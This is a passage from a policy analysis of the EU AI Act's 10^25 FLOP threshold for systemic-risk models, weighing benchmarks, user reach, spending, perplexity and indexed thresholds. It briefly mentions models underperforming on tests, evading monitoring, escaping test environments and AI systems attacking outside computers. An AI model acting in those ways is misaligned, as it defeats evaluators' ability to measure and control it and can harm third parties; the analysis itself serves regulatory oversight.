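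Erben and colleagues conclude that training compute is still the best proxy available before a model's release, but that its link with capability has weakened. They find no purely scientific way to set the threshold. More efficient algorithms could justify lowering it over time, but it could also be raised because society is getting better at coping with a given level of AI and a regulator can assess only a limited number of models. They favour 10^26 FLOP, with reviews twice a year, because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

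Anthropic's disclosure raises a problem for that recommendation, because most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, would have fallen outside the presumption at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish said that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Erben and colleagues could not have known Anthropic's figures, and they warned that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

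The disclosure also complicates one of their enforcement ideas, which is to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. The developer may have under-reported, but an honest developer with better algorithms would get the same result.

The graded questions that Burden and colleagues used in the study on categorisation are suited to deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A high average score on them does not show that a model is among the most advanced, although the same kind of scores could help identify those models.

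In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) examines tests for dangers such as harmful manipulation and loss of control. Vanschoren recommends testing in tiers, reserving the more rigorous and expensive safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk fields. Vanschoren also finds that accurate classification needs robust, standardised safety benchmarks, and urges policymakers to encourage their development.

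Tiers would save work, but a model can do well on a safety benchmark because it has learned to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission does not accept such safeguards as a reason to remove the systemic-risk label, so a benchmark would be useful for classification only if it measured what the model could do without them.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, because some risks, such as those from biased answers, become systemic through wide use. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes the number of users as a possible key indicator under the Act. Training compute is almost no help in identifying this kind of risk. A mediocre model trained with little compute that screens millions of job applications may do more harm through bias than a highly capable one with a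 few thousand users.

### Benchmarks, users and spending as substitutes

Each of the proposed alternatives measures something that compute leaves out, but most of them are available later.

| Measure | What it reflects | When it is available | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Effort spent on training | Before training | Distil a larger model, or rely on computation at the time of use |
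| Benchmark scores | Performance on chosen tasks | After training | Make the model underperform during tests |
| Number of users | Spread through the market | After release | Distribute the model through other companies |
| Research spending | Size of the developer | Before training, from past accounts | Move spending to partners or label it differently |
| Perplexity | Quality of pre-training | After pre-training | Worsen the score without weakening the model |

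Benchmarks come closest to the Act's criterion, which is how a model compares with the best. They would have picked out R1 and ranked GPT-4.5 below o3. But the results depend on which benchmarks the regulator chooses, as shown by the one Epoch AI measure that disagreed with the others, and on how much computation the model may use during the test. A rule based on scores would have to specify both, and the regulator would have to update it as models mastered the old tests. A company planning its first large training run could only guess its model's score, so it could not use a benchmark threshold to decide whether to notify the Commission in advance.

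The number of users is a poor guide to capability. Faisal reports that the most capable model on Anthropic's published curve is an internal system the company has not released. Such a model would have no reach if measured by customers, although it might need supervision the most. Reach makes more sense as an addition to compute, for risks that come from wide use, and Annex XIII already allows the Commission to consider it.

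A test based on the developer would apply to all of a company's advanced models if the company spent enough on AI research. This would avoid arguments over where one model ends and the next begins, and a developer could not escape the test by dividing its compute among several models. The test would be easy to apply early, because companies know their budgets before they train anything, and it would spare university groups.

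But research spending does not measure how capable any particular model is. A large company with a weak model would have the duties, while a small one that distilled a strong model might not. Accountants could also disagree over how to count joint ventures, discounted computing from an investor, and engineers who work on both research and products. Such a test would fit badly with Chapter V, whose systemic-risk duties depend on the model. The Commission can update the compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, but classifying companies instead would probably require new legislation.

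### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare the perplexity of their models and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so better models have lower perplexity. A model that typically gives each correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten. Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

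Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. A developer that gets twice as much from each operation will have a lower perplexity, even if its compute stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A compute threshold would not reflect such a change if it came from better methods.

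But perplexity leaves out everything after pre-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures and notes that perplexity hardly changed between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nobody who used both would think they were equally capable. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

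Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

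The second drawback is that developers could game the measure. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could worsen its loss figure at almost no cost by adjusting how it trains, without weakening the model. In Ivanov's deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to something that occurs in ordinary text, yet it could be extremely capable. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more formally that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident each model is.

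Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The EU's count creates less of this incentive because it counts operations in reinforcement learning and pre-training equally.

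Both companies have an interest in which measure is adopted, but OpenAI's models support Kaplan's first objection, and Ivanov's results suggest that it holds more widely. Ivanov estimates that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, but this assumes that his findings for open-weight models also apply to closed ones, which he doubts. For the EU, measuring perplexity would account for gains from better algorithms but not from reinforcement learning or extra computation at the time of use. The AI Office would also need its own secret test data and access to each base model. Otherwise, it would have to trust figures that each company had measured in its own way.

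Kaplan would track perplexity alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. This would give a much fuller picture than any single number, but it would suit the few companies that already run such tests better than a developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At present, that developer needs only an estimate of its compute to know that it does not have to notify the Commission.

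## Attempts to raise or index the 10^25 FLOP threshold

Negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the final talks on the AI Act, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. A month earlier, France, Germany and Italy had argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for large models. As a compromise, the Act set two levels of duties and reserved the heavier level for a few of the most powerful models.

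The 10^25 FLOP threshold was aimed at models already on sale, in practice OpenAI's GPT-4 and its closest rivals. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes 10^25 as the scale of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 was aimed at the next generation of models. It required companies to report models above 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used at the time.

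In recital 111 of the AI Act, the negotiators called the 10^25 FLOP figure an "initial threshold" and wrote that it should change as technology and industry change.

### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* correctly describes this as a statutory duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The Article does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Of its two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP.

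Article 51(3) also sets no deadline, so it would be hard to take the Commission to court for doing nothing. In 2015 the EU's General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but that law set a deadline.

Article 97, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) partly rewrote, sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the delegated act can enter into force sooner.

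Parliament and the Council can accept or reject the delegated act but cannot amend it, for example by replacing 10^26 with 5 × 10^25. Under the EU treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so a change takes effect unless its opponents reach one of those majorities. France and Germany could not block a change on their own, nor can they force the Commission to propose one.

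Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power, though acts already in force would remain valid. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless either institution objects.

### The pressure in 2025

France was the first to ask for a change to the threshold. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a French government paper of 20 January 2025, written as input to the Commission's plans for simplifying EU law. France wanted the Commission to update the threshold, along with the criteria and indicators for classifying models, before the duties began to apply on 2 August.

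That date was barely feasible. To leave three months for objections, the Commission would have had to adopt an act by early May, about 100 days after the paper. The outside experts advising its Joint Research Centre did not finish their work until June.

In the same paper, France asked for a pause in new legislation, which fits its choice of a delegated act over reopening the AI Act. It also wanted the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of dominant technology companies, to the whole AI value chain. France seems to have wanted lighter rules for smaller European developers and tighter ones for their largest foreign competitors. The paper reportedly named no new figure for the threshold.

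DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day the paper was dated, which made the question harder. Within a few months, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. No single number could have addressed both problems. Regnier said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. The law firm thought that raising it would suit the Commission's promise to cut red tape, and that lowering it would reflect DeepSeek's gains in efficiency.

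The experts who had drafted the safety chapter of the code of practice intervened on 10 July 2025, the day the code came out. Their chairs were Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald. In a statement that accompanies an online edition of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties. They thought 10^25 may have been appropriate when the Act passed, but that it might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They listed four things the Commission could do:

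- update the threshold;
- set up a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the label;
- explore thresholds based on something other than compute, including capabilities;
- state in its enforcement priorities that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier.

MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised the statement as a call to increase the threshold. The statement uses the word "updating" and contains no figure, although according to *The EU Code of Practice* the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26. MLex's reading is still fair, because concern about too many models exceeding the threshold is a reason to raise it.

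However, the chairs were counting providers, and the forecasts that worried them were of models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from only twelve developers, a number within the range the chairs had planned for. A forecast of hundreds of models by 2028 does not imply hundreds of companies, because OpenAI and Google alone release many models a year. The number of providers will surely grow too, but probably more slowly.

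Eight days later the Commission published its guidelines, which left the 10^25 FLOP threshold unchanged. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by the end of the month the Commission planned to revisit the threshold and to brief member states at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission preferred to keep the change separate from its wider simplification of digital law, presumably because a delegated act would change only the threshold, while a new law would let Parliament and the governments renegotiate the rest.

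The French and German argument was mostly about the future, since the French company Mistral was the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list. But Mistral already had a real stake in the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so doubling the threshold would have left the model just above it, and tripling it would have put the model below it.

In October the Joint Research Centre published its experts' recommendation of 10^26, but no delegated act followed that year.

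### From priority to silence in 2026

In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of the secondary rules it planned to adopt under the AI Act that year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, below the procedural rules for enforcement and fines. Simmons & Simmons' client briefing *AI View* (2026) mentions a delegated act "tentatively scheduled for 2026" that might revise the threshold.

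Citing the same document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models to a second list of "de-prioritised" items. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether this ruled them out for the year. The item probably refers to the Commission's power under Article 52(4) to refine the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

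Raising the threshold before sharpening the criteria for designation seems backwards to anyone worried about developers who build capable models with less compute. If the Commission raises the threshold, more of these models will fall below it, and the Commission will be able to bring them in only by designating them. Sharper criteria would be most useful before the threshold rises or at the same time.

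According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold by 9 April, although experts and governments had urged it to. This suggests that the Commission was undecided four months before its enforcement powers began. It is consistent with the February list, because a review can leave the threshold unchanged.

The legislators could have changed the threshold themselves in the Digital Omnibus, but they did not. The European Union adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, after a vote in Parliament on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Article 51, which sets the threshold, is unchanged. The legislators replaced parts of Article 97 but kept the power to change the threshold on the list of delegated powers, with the same periods for objecting.

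The Omnibus did help smaller companies in other ways, such as lowering the maximum fines for mid-sized firms under Article 99. But fines for model developers come under Article 101, so a mid-sized developer just above 10^25 FLOP gained nothing from that change.

As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted an act to change it. Uuk reports that at its 18 November meeting the AI Board discussed industrial strategy, road tests of autonomous vehicles and a review of technological developments, but his summary does not include a new threshold. The Board expects to meet next in early March.

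Less than four weeks remain in 2026, the tentative date for an act. Even if the Commission adopted one before Christmas, it could take effect in late March 2027 at the earliest, unless Parliament and the Council both waived their right to object.

A more important date is 2 August 2027, when older models must comply. These include many that supporters of a higher threshold think are covered needlessly, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. To be sure a new threshold is in force by then, the Commission would have to notify Parliament and the Council by 2 February 2027, or by 2 May if neither extends its three-month objection period. If it misses those dates, Meta and Mistral may have to set up safety testing and incident reporting for models that a later act would exempt.

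### A single rise to 10^26

The simplest proposal is to change one digit. Developers would understand it at once, and their methods of counting would stay the same.

In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered only two models on Epoch AI's list, Grok-3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. The code's drafters had named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the duties were meant for. On Epoch AI's estimates, the presumption would have applied only to Claude Opus 4 among these three. The Commission could have designated the other two, but only after examining each one.

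Training runs have grown since then. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed American safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that this is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27 FLOP, and that it could burden smaller developers and help richer ones. If he is right about the leading models, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would now be a tenth of their training compute. It would still not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models.

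A single rise to 10^26 FLOP would also soon be outdated. If the largest training run is now 10^27 FLOP and frontier compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, 10^26 will be 100 times below the frontier in about 17 months, as Sacks says 10^25 is today. The Commission would face the same demands again in the spring of 2028.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also affect models below the new figure. An open-source model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would regain the exemption from most of the documentation if it met the other conditions. For example, if a successor to the Swiss model Apertus were trained with 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have two duties instead of the full set. The gap for altered models would also move up. An outside company could add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, taking the total above the new threshold, and nobody would have to notify the Commission.

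### A threshold tied to the largest training runs

An indexed threshold would rise as the largest training runs grow, so the Commission would not have to debate the level again every year or two. Kumar and Manning's proposed threshold, a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would keep the number of newly covered models roughly steady.

Suppose that on 1 January each year the Commission sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, but never below 10^25 FLOP. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in the 2026 row and Sacks's figure in the 2027 row, and assumes fivefold growth in later rows.

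| Year | Largest run so far (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Model at 6.4 × 10^25 | Model at 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered |
| 2027 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Not covered | Covered |
| 2028 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2029 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^27 | Not covered | Not covered |

The smaller model, which uses the same training compute as GPT-4.5, would leave the systemic-risk class after one year, and the larger model would leave after two. A developer that trained every model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have no systemic-risk duties from 2028 unless the Commission designated one of its models.

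The rule would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, which outsiders no longer know. The threshold for 2027 could range from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on whether the Commission relied on the public estimate for Grok 4 or Epoch AI's growth trend. The Commission should have better information than outsiders, because developers have to notify it of their compute. But if it published the threshold, competitors could multiply it by ten to work out the compute of the largest run, which is a trade secret.

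If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run, one very large run could also exempt every other developer from their duties. Suppose the five leading developers' largest runs are 10^28, 2 × 10^27, 10^27, 6 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would be 10^27, and only the first two developers would exceed it. If the Commission used a tenth of the median instead, the threshold would be 10^26 and all five would exceed it. The median is also harder to trace to one company, and a developer could not exempt its rivals by wasting compute.

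A more serious problem with the index is that it is tied to the amount of compute, not to what that compute can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms make each operation three times as productive every year. Under a fixed threshold, the best model a company can train below it improves each year as if the company had tripled its compute. If the threshold also rises fivefold each year, the annual improvement is equivalent to fifteen times the compute. After two years, a developer with no systemic-risk duties could have a model that would have taken 225 times the original threshold to train with the old methods. The model might still be well behind the frontier, but it could be far more dangerous than anything that worried the negotiators in 2023.

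It is doubtful that the Commission could write such a formula into a delegated act and have the threshold update automatically. Article 51(3) allows it to amend the threshold, and a formula is arguably a threshold, but Parliament and the Council would then get only one chance to object to all the future thresholds it produced. Adopting a new act each year, based on a published formula, would be safer, though each act would still have to wait for objections. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold a year, a threshold set at 1/10 of that run would fall to about 1/15 after a three-month wait and about 1/22 after six months.

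Developers would also need to know which year's threshold applied, since a large training run can begin in November and end in February. The Commission could use the threshold in force when pre-training starts. A company would then know which threshold applied to its model by the time it notified the Commission, but it might also postpone a run by a few weeks to get the next year's higher threshold.

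### A compute filter followed by a capability test

The third design would use compute only as a filter to decide which models to test. Developers would submit models above the filter for testing, and the full duties would apply only to models whose results put them near the frontier. Regnier's remark about benchmarks and the drafters' request for thresholds that consider capabilities both point toward this design. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* also calls compute an imprecise proxy for risk and expects methods of identifying risky models to evolve.

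This is the only one of the three designs that could fix both kinds of error. GPT-4.5 would be above the filter, but its developer could have shown that it was well behind o3. Being above the filter would also burden developers much less, so the Commission could lower it. A filter at 3 × 10^24 FLOP would include DeepSeek's R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24, and Apertus, at 6.3 × 10^24. Two Swiss universities would then have to test Apertus, their model, although the results would almost certainly release it from further duties.

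Both the law and staffing are obstacles to using the presumption only to prompt testing. Under Article 51(2), the presumption imposes the full duties immediately, and changing that would probably require new legislation. Without new legislation, the Commission could come close by publishing the scores it considers frontier-level and deciding quickly on providers' arguments against systemic-risk classification. That would amount to the fast route the code's drafters requested.

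Running or checking the tests would require staff. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began. In the Omnibus, legislators promised the AI Office "adequate resources", but made this subject to the normal budget procedure, so the promise doesn't guarantee any posts.

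Because a test can come only after training, the Commission would also have to decide whether the duties on security and risk assessment apply in the meantime. Applying them would save the developer little, but waiving them could leave a frontier model unsupervised during the months when someone might steal it or it might escape from a test environment.

### Why some safety researchers want a higher threshold

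Bengio, one of the best-known researchers warning about catastrophic risks from AI, signed a request to narrow the group of regulated models. Calls to raise a safety threshold usually come from companies that want fewer rules, and some did here. Shortly before the obligations for general-purpose models began, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on them, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

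The drafters' reasons were partly legal and partly practical. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and they applied that definition literally. They wrote the code for 5 to 15 providers, and it requires a written safety framework, repeated evaluations and a full risk assessment before release. If the same code had to fit a hundred companies, the smaller ones would press the Commission to weaken it for everybody. The AI Office would also have less time for the newest models if it spent time on models from 2024.

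The two groups that support raising the threshold agree on little besides the number. The code's drafters also wanted more staff, closer monitoring of the frontier and a channel for whistleblowers, whereas a government mainly concerned with Mistral's costs would be satisfied with the higher threshold alone. Whether raising it strengthened supervision would therefore depend on what else the Commission did at the same time. So far, the Commission has postponed the designation criteria, and its evaluation unit is small.

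### Why others would leave it alone

The argument that a 10^26 FLOP threshold would miss some frontier models has become stronger since July 2025, when one could still treat R1 as an exception. Anthropic's disclosure makes it harder to believe that 10^26 FLOP separates the frontier from everything else. By contrast, AI Frontiers wrote in July 2025 that 10^25 FLOP captured every frontier model. On this view, the present threshold risks the less serious mistake, because including a weak model costs its developer some money, while missing a dangerous one could do much greater harm to other people.

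Opponents of raising the threshold can also point out that a provider whose model has fallen behind the most advanced ones can already contest its systemic-risk classification. That process can be slow and costly, but a deadline of, say, 60 days for the Commission's decision would fix much of that without exempting any model that nobody has examined.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's code contains another partial remedy. Its recitals state that small and mid-sized providers should have simpler ways to comply and could be exempt from some reporting. That would help a start-up just above the threshold, but not Meta, which can afford to comply.

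Bertuzzi describes the choice as one between adaptability and legal predictability, and predictability does not clearly favour either keeping or changing the threshold. Developers plan large runs months ahead and have built their compliance around 10^25 FLOP, so frequent changes would make planning harder. But planning is also hard when everyone expects the Commission to change the threshold. A company starting a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP this month has to notify the Commission and prepare for Article 55, knowing that both might become unnecessary before its model is a year old.

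The politics have also shifted. In early 2025 the Commission was under pressure to cut red tape, and raising the threshold looked like an easy concession. By November 2026 it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about systems that had attacked outside computers, and the civil-society groups behind the open letter that Uuk summarises were arguing that the newest models had sharply increased systemic risk. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover both companies' largest models. But the Commission would have to explain why it was reducing the number of models it supervises in the middle of that inquiry, and it may find it easier to leave the threshold unchanged.
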